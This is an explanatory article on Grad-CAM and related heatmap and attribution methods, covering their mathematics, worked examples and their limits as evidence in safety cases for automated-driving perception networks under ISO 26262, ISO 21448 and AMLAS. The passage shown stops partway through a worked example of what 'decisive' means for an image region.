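# Grad-CAM and other gray-box explanation methods in the safety case for neural network perception

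## What does a safety case need to show about a perception network?

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) produces an image-sized heatmap that scores each region of an image by its importance to one of a neural network's outputs, such as the label "pedestrian". It is a gray-box method because it uses some of the trained network's internal values but does not fully explain the network's computation.

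Safety engineers are interested in methods such as Grad-CAM mainly for automated driving, but also for rail and aviation. Vehicles in these fields may rely on a perception network, a neural network that turns sensor data such as camera images into objects, classes or regions. Their developers justify the vehicle's safety in a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) and *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) both list heatmaps among the tools for checking a trained network offline. (DNN stands for deep neural network, a network with many layers; HAD and AD stand for highly automated and automated driving.) The value of such a check depends on what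 the safety case has to show.

### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case is structured as a tree, with a claim about the whole system at the top. Arguments break this claim into successively narrower ones until a piece of evidence, such as a test result, can support each one directly. Schwalbe, who takes the definition of a safety case from Bishop and Bloomfield (1998), allows deterministic, probabilistic and qualitative arguments.

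*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. If radar detects an object and a collision is less than four seconds away, a network examines the camera image to decide whether the object is a pedestrian. The top claim is that SMIRK brakes if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian. A hazard workshop identified two ways this could fail. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which carries a high risk of death, though the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something else, such as a traffic cone, which can be fatal too and leaves the driver no chance to intervene. The safety case therefore has a separate claim for each hazard, with a numerical target for the network. The network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and produce at most one false detection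 per thousand images within 80 metres. The evidence comes from tests on separate images, showing a simulated businesswoman, child and construction worker who do not appear in the training images.

SMIRK works only on rural single-lane roads, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h and with at most one pedestrian present. These conditions are its operational design domain. Even for this small domain, the safety case contains 34 documents and data sets. Borg and colleagues produced them by following AMLAS, a six-stage procedure from the University of York for arguing the safety of machine-learning components. None is an explanation of the network's outputs, so a safety case without heatmaps is possible, at least for a demonstrator that its makers say must never run in a real vehicle.

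The hard step is connecting a safety claim about the vehicle to one about the network. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) discuss an earlier template in which one sample claim limits crashes to 89 per million miles and another says a detector succeeds with traffic lights in 87% of images. The template doesn't show how the detection rate affects the crash rate. They propose counting only hazardous mistakes. Missing a distant car may be harmless, but missing an oncoming car in several consecutive images can cause a crash if the vehicle is waiting to turn left across its path. So they pair each hazardous driving situation with the sequences of mistakes that would cause a crash in it, and the safety case then has to set a limit on how often these pairs occur.

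SMIRK has a similar requirement that, in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the network miss a pedestrian in at most one image. A network with a good average miss rate can still fail this requirement. If it missed 7% of pedestrians and the misses were independent, about 4% of five-image runs would contain two or more misses, four times the 1% allowed.

Salay, Czarnecki and their co-authors also adopt the computer scientist John Rushby's rule that steps inside the tree should be deductive, with generalisation from samples only at the bottom, where evidence supports the narrowest claims. Heatmaps are computed on particular images, so they would have to be used at that level too.

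### From a wrong output to a hazard

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, 2018). But a perception network can endanger people even when its hardware and software work as built, for example by misclassifying a road sign as a car. ISO 21448, the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers such cases.

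In that standard, ISO (2022) describes them with a cause-and-effect model. A triggering condition is a specific condition in a driving scenario that activates a functional insufficiency. The insufficiency is a weakness of the intended function, such as an incomplete specification or limited technical performance. When the weakness is in one element of the vehicle, such as the perception network, it leads to a wrong output, called an "output insufficiency". A wrong output, alone or together with others, can contribute to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. Whether anyone is harmed also depends on the situation and on whether somebody regains control in time.

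ISO illustrates the model with emergency braking on a highway. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses a type of stop sign that is new to the network.

| Step in the model | Emergency brake | Unfamiliar stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Circumstances that make a road sign pass for a car | A new kind of sign that requires stopping |
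| Functional insufficiency | Low accuracy of perception | Poor generalisation, because training included no similar signs |
| Wrong output | "Vehicle ahead" | No correct recognition of the sign |
| Hazardous behaviour | Braking without cause | Driving on |

The chain can break at any point. If the network takes the unfamiliar sign for a different sign that also requires stopping, the output is wrong but the vehicle still behaves safely. Sämann and colleagues make the same distinction, calling the network's wrong output an error and the vehicle's misbehaviour a failure, and they stress that only some errors lead to failures. A study of the network alone, with heatmaps or any other method, can follow the chain only as far as the wrong output.

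ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI components and offers principles for building a safety argument for each project. It focuses on machine learning in general and, according to ISO's summary, does not go into specific methods such as deep neural networks. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi and colleagues (2026) searched these three documents and AMLAS for clauses that call for explanations and graded how strong each demand was.

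### Why the methods for ordinary software do not carry over

Engineers who write conventional automotive software start from a complete specification. They refine it step by step into code, check each step against the one before, and record how the code traces to the requirements and the requirements to the hazards. ISO 26262 assumes this process, but developing a neural network departs from it at several points.

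The first difficulty is the specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) ask in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Developers can use partial rules, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, to filter out false detections. But human categories such as "pedestrian" seem to need examples as well as rules, which is why developers train a network on images instead of programming it. The training images cannot replace the missing specification, because a specification covers every input of a certain kind, possibly infinitely many, while a training set contains only the cases that somebody collected. Training does not check the network either, because it only fits the network to those cases.

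Code review fails for a different reason. In a walk-through, engineers follow the program's logic step by step, but a trained network's logic lies in its weights, the many numbers adjusted during training. A reviewer who reads them learns almost nothing about how the network recognizes pedestrians. Some rules for good code, such as the ban on using one variable name for several purposes, don't apply to a network at all.

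*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes tracing high-level requirements to the training data, rather than to code as in ordinary software. A reviewer, whose comments appear with the paper, welcomed the work but objected that such links give no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. The objection seems right, because a developer can show that the requirement "detect pedestrians at dusk" led to ten thousand images of pedestrians at dusk, but the network may still have learned something else from those images.

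In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) calculated what share of the software methods in ISO 26262 remains usable for machine learning. They counted each highly recommended method twice and each recommended one once, then averaged the share over the standard's four risk levels. They treated testing separately from verification, which includes inspections and walk-throughs.

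| Situation | Share of verification left | Share of testing left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A pedestrian detector usually lacks both a full specification and an interpretable implementation. Salay and Czarnecki give no figure for that combination, but a detector that lacks both can hardly score higher than the lower number in each column, which is about a quarter of verification and half of testing. The scores predate the second edition of ISO 26262, published in December 2018, so they are best read as a rough measure.

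In the same work, the two engineers argue that someone who could follow a pedestrian classifier's reasoning would notice bad logic even without a specification, because every human is an expert at recognising pedestrians. If they are right, a readable network would restore part of the walk-through. Their argument does not show that a heatmap makes a network readable in this sense.

### Incomprehensibility as a safety concern

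*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), by Willers, Sudholt and other engineers at the supplier Bosch, lists nine "safety concerns", meaning underlying issues that may harm the safety of a system. One is incomprehensible behaviour, which, among other effects, obstructs fault tree analysis, a standard technique in which engineers work back from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Engineers can often see that a network failed but can't find a cause to enter in the tree.

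Abrecht and colleagues later expanded the list to fourteen concerns in four groups:

- the open world, which no data set covers fully and which changes over time, for instance when electric scooters appear on the roads;
- the data, with problems such as wrong labels or test images that closely resemble training images;
- the characteristics of deep networks, among them brittleness (small changes in the input can cause large changes in the output) and unreliable estimates of uncertainty;
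- analysis and evaluation, for example average scores that give a distant pedestrian the same weight as a near one.

Abrecht and colleagues trace the incomprehensibility of deep networks to two sources. First, engineers used to design by hand the features that a vision system extracts from an image, and understood them. A deep network learns its own features, and most of these are counterintuitive to people, especially when the input is raw pixels. Second, the large number of neurons and the non-linear functions between them obscure how the features lead to the output. A safety case should identify the sources of errors and show how the developers have dealt with them. If nobody can explain how the network produces an output, the developers have too little evidence for that part of the argument, and evaluation is limited to "mostly statistical tests of a black box".

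Statistical tests are still evidence, and SMIRK's safety case relies heavily on them. The 7% target shows their limit, because a network that misses 7% of pedestrians more or less at random can have the same overall miss rate as one that misses nearly every person in a wheelchair. Testers can tell the two apart by measuring the miss rate for wheelchair users separately, if they think to do so and have enough images. Abrecht and colleagues similarly note that two networks with equal measured performance may have entirely different weaknesses, none of them obvious.

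Incomprehensibility does not fit the ISO 21448 model neatly. Abrecht and colleagues define every safety concern as a source of a functional insufficiency, but they describe incomprehensibility mainly as a handicap for the people who assess the network. The older definition by Willers and colleagues is looser and fits better, since it also covers black-box characteristics that merely make safety hard to judge. People's lack of understanding does not cause a network to miss a pedestrian. Even a perfect explanation therefore leaves the network as safe or unsafe as it was, and any gain in safety has to come from what engineers do about the weaknesses they find.

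### Black-box, gray-box and white-box access

In this context, "black box" means that people don't understand how the network works, even though its developers can print every weight. For an explanation method, the term describes what information about the network the method uses.

A black-box method uses only the network's inputs and outputs. RISE, for example, hides parts of an image behind many different masks, records the network's prediction for each masked version, and adds up the masks, each weighted by its prediction. The 2021 survey *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* calls RISE "model-agnostic" because it works regardless of what lies between input and output.

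White-box access means that a method can use the network's whole computation, including every weight and connection. Formal verification, which mathematically proves that a property holds for every input in a defined set, needs this access. Sämann and colleagues describe how it exploits the piecewise linear structure of many networks, and reported in 2020 that it did not yet scale to state-of-the-art networks.

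Gray-box methods lie between black-box and white-box methods. Grad-CAM summarises the activations of one layer and the corresponding gradients in a map.

Terms for these methods vary. Schwalbe sorts heatmaps into white-box methods, which include those based on gradients, and black-box methods, which cover up or disturb parts of the image. She has good reason to call gradient methods white-box, because computing a gradient means running backwards through the later layers, which requires their weights. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* instead calls Grad-CAM "model-specific". The term "gray-box" usefully distinguishes Grad-CAM from formal verification, which accounts for the entire computation and can therefore support much stronger claims. Here, "gray-box" covers any method that reads activations or gradients without accounting for the entire computation.

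### Activations, scores and gradients

A network consists of layers. Each layer processes the numbers it receives, applies a simple function (the activation function) and passes the results on. The last layer outputs the prediction.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image matches the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. Later convolutional layers do the same with the results of earlier ones, so their filters can respond to more complex patterns.

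An activation is the number a filter outputs at one position for one image. Activations change with every image, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training. A filter's activations for an image form a grid called a feature map, or channel, so a layer with 512 filters has 512 feature maps.

The class score is the number that the network computes for one class, say 4.1 for "pedestrian" and 1.3 for "cyclist". A function called softmax usually converts the scores into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading these values as the chance that the prediction is correct. Softmax divides the total among a fixed list of classes, even when an object on the road belongs to none of them.

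A gradient measures how sensitive one number is to another. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the pedestrian score by 0.02, the gradient of the score with respect to that activation is about 2. A negative gradient means that the score falls as the activation rises, and a gradient of zero means that a tiny change makes no difference. In the notation of *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the gradient is $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$, where $y^c$ is the score for class $c$ and $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over each feature map to get that map's weight. The gradient is reliable only for very small changes from the activations that the current image produces. If an activation dropped to zero because a parked van hid the pedestrian's legs, the score might change by far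 more or far less than the gradient suggests.

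## How does Grad-CAM produce a heatmap, and what are the alternatives?

Grad-CAM weights each feature map of one convolutional layer by its effect on a chosen output, then adds up the weighted maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed the method in *Grad-CAM* (2016) to work on existing convolutional networks without changes or retraining. Safety engineers can therefore apply it to the same network that will run in the vehicle.

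### From feature maps to a heatmap

An engineer starts by choosing a layer, usually the last convolutional one. Its filters tend to respond to meaningful patterns such as object parts, and its feature maps record where each pattern occurs. The fully connected layers that often follow lose this spatial information. When Selvaraju and colleagues moved to earlier convolutional layers, the heatmaps got progressively worse, because the filters there respond to simpler features in smaller areas of the image.

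The drawback of the last layer is its coarse grid. In VGG-16, an image classifier that the Grad-CAM paper uses in many experiments, the last feature maps measure 14 by 14 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each cell corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels, so a distant pedestrian can fit inside one cell.

The engineer also chooses which output to explain, such as the class score $y^c$ for "pedestrian". Grad-CAM uses the score before softmax. After softmax, the value for "pedestrian" can rise just because the "cyclist" score falls, so its gradient would mix evidence for a pedestrian with evidence against a cyclist.

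A backward pass then computes the gradient of this score with respect to every activation in the layer. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each feature map, which gives one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Grad-CAM treats each feature map as a detector for one pattern and averages the map's gradients to estimate how much that pattern counts toward the class, wherever it appears. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried the largest gradient in each map, which worked less well. Averaging evens out the noise in individual gradients but discards their positions, so only the activations determine where the heat appears.

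The last formula adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Software enlarges this grid to the size of the image by blending the values of neighbouring cells, and usually rescales the values so that the highest appears red. The blending produces the heatmap's smooth outlines, which contain no detail beyond the original grid. The procedure takes one forward pass through the network and a backward pass that stops at the chosen layer.

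### A worked example with two feature maps

Suppose that a layer has only two feature maps, each with four cells. The first responds to heads and the second to bicycle wheels. For one image, their activations are

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

so there is a head at the top left and a wheel at the bottom right. Let every gradient of the pedestrian score be 0.5 in the first map and −1 in the second. The averages are then $\alpha_1=0.5$ and $\alpha_2=-1$, and the weighted sum is

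$$0.5\,A^1-1\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}\ \xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\ \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The heatmap marks the head and leaves the wheel blank.

The dropped value of −2 meant the wheel counted against "pedestrian". Selvaraju and colleagues remove such values because negative regions probably belong to other classes. Without this step, their heatmaps sometimes highlighted more than the target class and located objects less accurately.

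A blank cell can therefore mean either that a region had no effect or that it lowered the score. An engineer can separate the two cases by reversing the sign of the gradients and repeating the calculation, which here gives 2 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. Selvaraju and colleagues call this second map a counterfactual explanation, because removing what it highlights should raise the network's confidence. A safety engineer can use it to find what held a pedestrian's score down.

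### Class activation mapping as a special case

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, developed for one kind of network. In such a network, the last convolutional layer leads to a pooling step that reduces each feature map to a single number, its sum or average. The class score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights $w_k^c$ that the network learned in training. If the pooling step takes the sum, the score is

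$$y^c=\sum_k w_k^c\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\sum_{i,j}\underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}}_{\text{CAM heatmap}}$$

Changing the order of summation turns the score into a sum over positions, so each cell of the heatmap holds that position's exact share of the score. The gradient of the score with respect to any activation in map $k$ is $w_k^c$, so the average gradient is also $w_k^c$, and Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM except that it removes negative values. If the network pools by averaging, the weights differ by a constant factor, which disappears when the software rescales the heatmap.

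The worked example fits this case because the gradients are the same throughout each map. If its layer feeds directly into such a pooling step, the pedestrian score is $0.5\times4-1\times2=0$. The wheel's negative contribution cancels the head's positive one, but the final heatmap shows only the head. After rescaling, the head's cell is as red as the hottest cell for a confidently recognised pedestrian, so engineers need to read the score alongside the heatmap.

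To use CAM on existing classifiers, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the fully connected layers, add the pooling step and train the networks further on 1.3 million images. In most cases, accuracy fell by one or two percentage points. Grad-CAM leaves the network unchanged, so it avoids the extra training and the loss of accuracy. But when several non-linear layers follow the chosen layer, Grad-CAM's weights describe the network's behaviour only approximately, and the heatmap's cells no longer add up to the score.

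### Other ways to weight the feature maps

Many later methods keep the weighted sum and change the weights. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers on CAM-style methods and found that most differ in how they estimate the weights, which layer they use and how they evaluate the result. According to the review, gradient-based methods are fast, but gradients measure local sensitivity and can vanish or become noisy.

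Score-CAM does not use gradients. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, uses it as a mask and takes the network's score for the masked image as the map's weight. A layer with 512 feature maps therefore requires 512 extra runs of the network. Ablation-CAM removes feature maps and measures how the score changes. LayerCAM uses the positive gradients separately at each position, which lets it recover finer detail from earlier layers.

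Finer-CAM explains why one class scores higher than a similar one, which could help when a network confuses two speed-limit signs. An ordinary heatmap for either sign might cover the whole disc, but a Finer-CAM heatmap comparing the two should concentrate on the digits.

### Attribution methods outside the CAM family

Attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, divide credit for an output among parts of the input. The simplest method takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the image's pixels, $\partial y^c/\partial x_i$, and displays its size. This map is finer than Grad-CAM's, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that such maps look nearly identical for different classes in the same image. A gradient also misses evidence whose effect on the score has saturated. For example, if the score is $f(x)=\min(x,1)$ and the input is 2, the gradient is zero because a small change to the input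 has no effect, even though setting the input to 0 would reduce the score to 0.

Integrated gradients address saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, to the real image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial y^c\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the small example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, so the credit is $2\times0.5=1$, the whole change in the score. In general, the credits add up to the difference between the scores of the image and the baseline. However, the credits depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a pure black pixel receives no credit because $x_i-x'_i$ is zero, so a pedestrian's black coat would be blank in the heatmap no matter how much it affected the score.

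Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each neuron $k$ distributes its relevance $R_k$ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, where $a_j$ is the activation of input $j$ and $w_{jk}$ the weight of its connection:

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{\sum_{j'}a_{j'}w_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its sum, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. Practical versions modify the rule to avoid dividing by a sum close to zero. LRP also needs a suitable rule for every type of layer, so a new network design can require new code.

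SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The members here are $n$ regions of the image, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible. The credit for region $i$ is its average contribution over all orders in which the regions could appear:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

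Suppose the network's score for a pedestrian is 0 with everything hidden, 3 with only the head visible, 1 with only the legs visible and 5 with both visible. The head adds 3 if it appears first and 4 if it appears second, so it receives the average, 3.5, and the legs receive 1.5. An exact calculation for $n$ regions needs $2^n$ runs of the network, or about $10^{15}$ for 50 regions, so practical versions use a sample or an approximation.

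Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score drops. In the same example, covering the head lowers the score by 4 and covering the legs lowers it by 2. These drops add up to 6, more than the score, because the head and legs reinforce each other. The drops can also add up to less than the score. If either the head or the legs alone were enough for the full score, covering just one would change nothing, and occlusion would give both zero credit.

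Random masking reduces this problem by hiding many parts in different combinations. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define a pixel's importance as the average score over masks that leave the pixel visible. With $N$ random masks $M_n$ and a score $f$, they estimate the importance of pixel $\lambda$ as

$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}f(x\odot M_n)\,M_n(\lambda)$$

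where $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average value of the mask. They switch the cells of a small grid on or off at random, enlarge the grid smoothly and shift it by a random amount. Switching single pixels would create patterns that can change the score erratically, and there would be far too many combinations to sample.

| Method | Access to the network | Cost of one heatmap |
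|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Activations of one layer and gradients back to it | One forward and one partial backward pass |
| Plain gradients | Gradients back to the pixels | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients back to the pixels | A forward and a backward pass per step, typically for dozens of steps or more |
| LRP | All weights and activations | About one forward and one backward pass |
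| SHAP | Inputs and outputs, in its general form | $2^n$ runs if exact, often hundreds or thousands if sampled |
| Occlusion | Inputs and outputs | One run per patch position |
| RISE | Inputs and outputs | One run per mask, often thousands |

Black-box methods have an advantage when a carmaker buys a perception network from a supplier who does not disclose the network's internals. Methods that use gradients are usually faster, which can let engineers explain a whole test set instead of a few selected images.

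### Explaining one box from an object detector

A classifier produces one score per class for the whole image. An object detector proposes many boxes, each with corner coordinates, class probabilities and, in some designs, an objectness score for whether the box contains any object. An engineer therefore has to choose which box and which of its numbers to explain.

Grad-CAM's averaging causes trouble here. Imagine two pedestrians who activate the same feature map, and a box around the one at the top left whose score depends only on that cell:

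$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both pedestrians a value of 2, even though the second does not influence the box. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect in the detector YOLOv3, where Grad-CAM highlighted all objects of similar categories.

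Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, solve the problem by keeping a separate weight for every cell:

$$H^{(p)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Phi\Big(\frac{\partial Y^{(p)}}{\partial A^k}\Big)\circ A^k\Big)$$

Here $Y^{(p)}$ is one number for box $p$, $\circ$ multiplies cell by cell, and $\Phi$ smooths the gradients over a neighbourhood whose size depends on the object. Without smoothing, the example gives 8 for the first pedestrian and 0 for the second. $Y^{(p)}$ can be a class score or a box coordinate, so an engineer can ask separately why the detector classified the object as a pedestrian and why it placed the bottom edge of the box at the knees.

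ODAM heatmaps can still spill over onto neighbouring objects in crowded scenes. Zhao and Chan also propose a training method that makes the heatmaps of different objects more distinct. Because this method changes the detector, a safety case that used it would need test results for the retrained version.

D-RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues propose, extends random masking to detectors. For every masked image, it compares the target box $d_t$ with all the boxes $d_j$ that the detector now proposes and keeps the highest similarity:

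$$s(d_t,d_j)=\mathrm{IoU}(L_t,L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert}\cdot O_j$$

The first factor, intersection over union (IoU), is the area the two boxes $L_t$ and $L_j$ share, divided by the area they cover together. The second measures how well their class probabilities $P$ agree, and $O_j$ is the objectness score of the new box. Because the formula multiplies the factors, a box in the wrong place gets a low similarity even if its class is right. The heatmap is the sum of all masks, each weighted by its highest similarity.

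With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for the detector Faster R-CNN. At the slower rate, 10,000 test images would take one graphics processor almost 20 days. Zhao and Chan report that ODAM produces a heatmap in about 2 milliseconds.

D-RISE, the slower method, can explain a missed object, which matters greatly in a safety analysis. An engineer draws a box around a missed pedestrian, for example, and uses it as the target. In one such case, a detector missed a backpack, but D-RISE highlighted its straps. Petsiuk and colleagues infer that the network had picked up useful features and that the failure probably came later, perhaps in the step that removes duplicate boxes. A blank map would suggest that the network never learned the necessary features. Petsiuk and colleagues also argue that gradient methods cannot explain a miss because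 there is no output to start from. The final list of detections has no such output, but many detectors also compute low-scoring candidate boxes and discard them. If one of these fits the pedestrian, an engineer with access to it could compute its gradient.

D-RISE also showed that detectors often rely on things outside the bounding box, such as ski poles for detecting skis or a tap for a sink. Some detector versions of Grad-CAM cannot reveal this. *SAM-Sode* (2026), a paper on detecting tiny bacteria, restricts the Grad-CAM sum to the part of each feature map inside the detected box. This prevents confusion with neighbouring objects, but it also guarantees that all the heat falls within the box. Such a version is unsuitable for checking whether a detector recognises pedestrians partly by the zebra crossing beneath them.

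### Explaining a segmented region

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, for instance "road" or "pavement", and so computes a separate set of class scores for each pixel. Grad-CAM works with any output that has a gradient, so an engineer can select a set of pixels $P$ and explain the sum of their scores for one class:

$$y^c=\sum_{(u,v)\in P}y^c_{uv}$$

The rest of the procedure stays the same. The set can be a single pixel, one connected region or every pixel with a certain label, depending on what needs explaining. If a network labels a strip of pavement as road, a sum over the strip alone shows which surroundings support the wrong label, such as a lowered kerb or a parked car, whereas a sum over the whole image would mostly reflect the real road.

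Much of the research on CAM and segmentation uses a classifier's heatmaps as rough outlines for training a segmentation network, which saves people from labelling every pixel. Selvaraju and colleagues replaced CAM maps with Grad-CAM maps for this purpose and raised the overlap with the correct regions from 44.6 to 49.6 on a standard data set. Success at this task is weak evidence that a heatmap is a good explanation, because a training outline should cover the whole object, while an explanation should cover only what the network used.

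### Vision transformers

Many newer perception networks are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Their attention layers then update each token using information from every other token, whereas a convolutional filter combines only neighbouring values.

An engineer can apply Grad-CAM to a transformer by arranging the patch tokens in a grid and treating each position in the tokens' vectors as a feature map. Many transformer classifiers compute the class from a special class token, which the patch tokens no longer influence after the last attention layer. The patch tokens' gradients there are all zero, so the engineer has to choose an earlier layer. A late token may also contain information from distant parts of the image. A hot cell then shows that the token mattered, but the decisive information may have come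 from another patch.

In a transformer, the attention weights can serve as an alternative, since they measure how strongly each token draws on the others. Eshghi and colleagues caution that attention alone is not an explanation, because information also travels through the network by other routes. Some methods therefore combine attention with gradients or trace relevance through all the layers, much as LRP does.

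The structure of transformer-based detectors makes it easier to assign attention to objects. The DETR family uses a fixed set of "object queries", each of which gathers information from the image and can produce one box. *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) traces the query behind a box through six layers and merges its attention maps into one heatmap. The method needs neither gradients nor repeated runs.

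They compared it with older methods on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, using only correctly detected objects. The table gives their results for the original DETR detector. A "hit" means the hottest point lies inside the correct box.

| Method | Hits | Seconds per object |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 5% | 0.44 |
| ODAM | 58% | 0.45 |
| D-RISE, 2,000 masks | 40% | 6.7 |
| EIVE | 78% | 0.34 |

Grad-CAM's poor result is expected, because the method cannot separate objects of the same class in a crowded street. The times also offer a rough comparison for Zhao and Chan's 2 milliseconds, although the two teams used different detectors and may have timed different steps. The hit rate increases when heat falls on the object, even if the detector relied on something else. It therefore measures location and cannot replace a test of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the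 network computed.

### Driving models that output a trajectory

Vision-language-action models combine an image encoder and a language model in a single system that takes camera images and outputs a planned trajectory, often with a written reason for it. Such a model may have no convolutional feature maps for Grad-CAM to weight and no "pedestrian" score to explain.

Priyadershi and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as "architecturally inapplicable" to the NVIDIA driving model they tested, so they could judge it only by the kind of output it produces. They do not explain why it is inapplicable. Their finding concerns one model and does not rule out gradient heatmaps for all driving systems. *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026) presents Grad-CAM maps for VAD-Base, a model that also plans a trajectory from camera images. As first published,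 VAD processes its images with a convolutional network, so it has the feature maps that Grad-CAM needs. The engineer still has to choose a number to explain, such as the car's sideways position after three seconds.

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, took another route with Alpamayo 1, a model that has a 27-block image encoder, a 36-layer language model and a separate component that generates trajectories. They argue that pixel heatmaps are hard to check in dense traffic. Instead, they removed one object at a time from 210 street scenes, using an image generator to fill the gap with plausible background, and measured how far the planned path moved. For $T$ points along the path, their main measure is the average distance between the mean trajectories before and after the removal:

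$$\mathrm{AD}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert\bar p^{\,\text{removed}}_t-\bar p^{\,\text{original}}_t\big\rVert$$

Removing a red traffic light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket.

These rankings were unstable. The model generates trajectories partly at random, and when Panda and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds, only about 6% of objects kept their exact rank, and about 40% of the objects in the top three stayed there. They conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object, but random variation between trajectories could produce the same pattern. The test conditions were also unusual because the model received a single still image from the front camera and blank inputs from the others.

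A further limitation is that image heatmaps distribute credit only among parts of the image, while these models also receive other inputs. If the planned path depends mainly on the car's previous movements, a rescaled heatmap will still show a bright red area somewhere. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, examined Impromptu-VLA, whose text prompt contains the car's current state and its movements over the previous three seconds. They replaced the image with noise, removed it, discarded up to 90% of the image tokens or shuffled their positions. Some of these changes had little effect on the model's behaviour, while others strongly affected safety in simulated driving.

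The written reasons do not fill this gap. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) changed the meaning of the reasoning in four driving models and found that the trajectory changed only slightly compared with when the cameras were blanked. A model can therefore output "pedestrian ahead" as the reason for braking even though its trajectory hardly depends on that sentence.

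## What does a heatmap tell you about the decisive parts of an image?

Engineers often read a heatmap as showing which parts of an image were decisive for the network's output. "Decisive" can mean at least four things, and a region can be decisive in one sense but not in another. Attribution methods differ in which sense they measure.

### Four meanings of "decisive"

Consider an image of a pedestrian on a zebra crossing and a simple network that looks for evidence in three regions. The evidence has a strength of $h=6$ for the head, $l=2$ for the legs and $c=1$ for the crossing. The network counts evidence from the head only up to 4, so the score is

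$$y=\min(h,4)+l+c=4+2+1=7$$

It reports a pedestrian if the score is at least 5.

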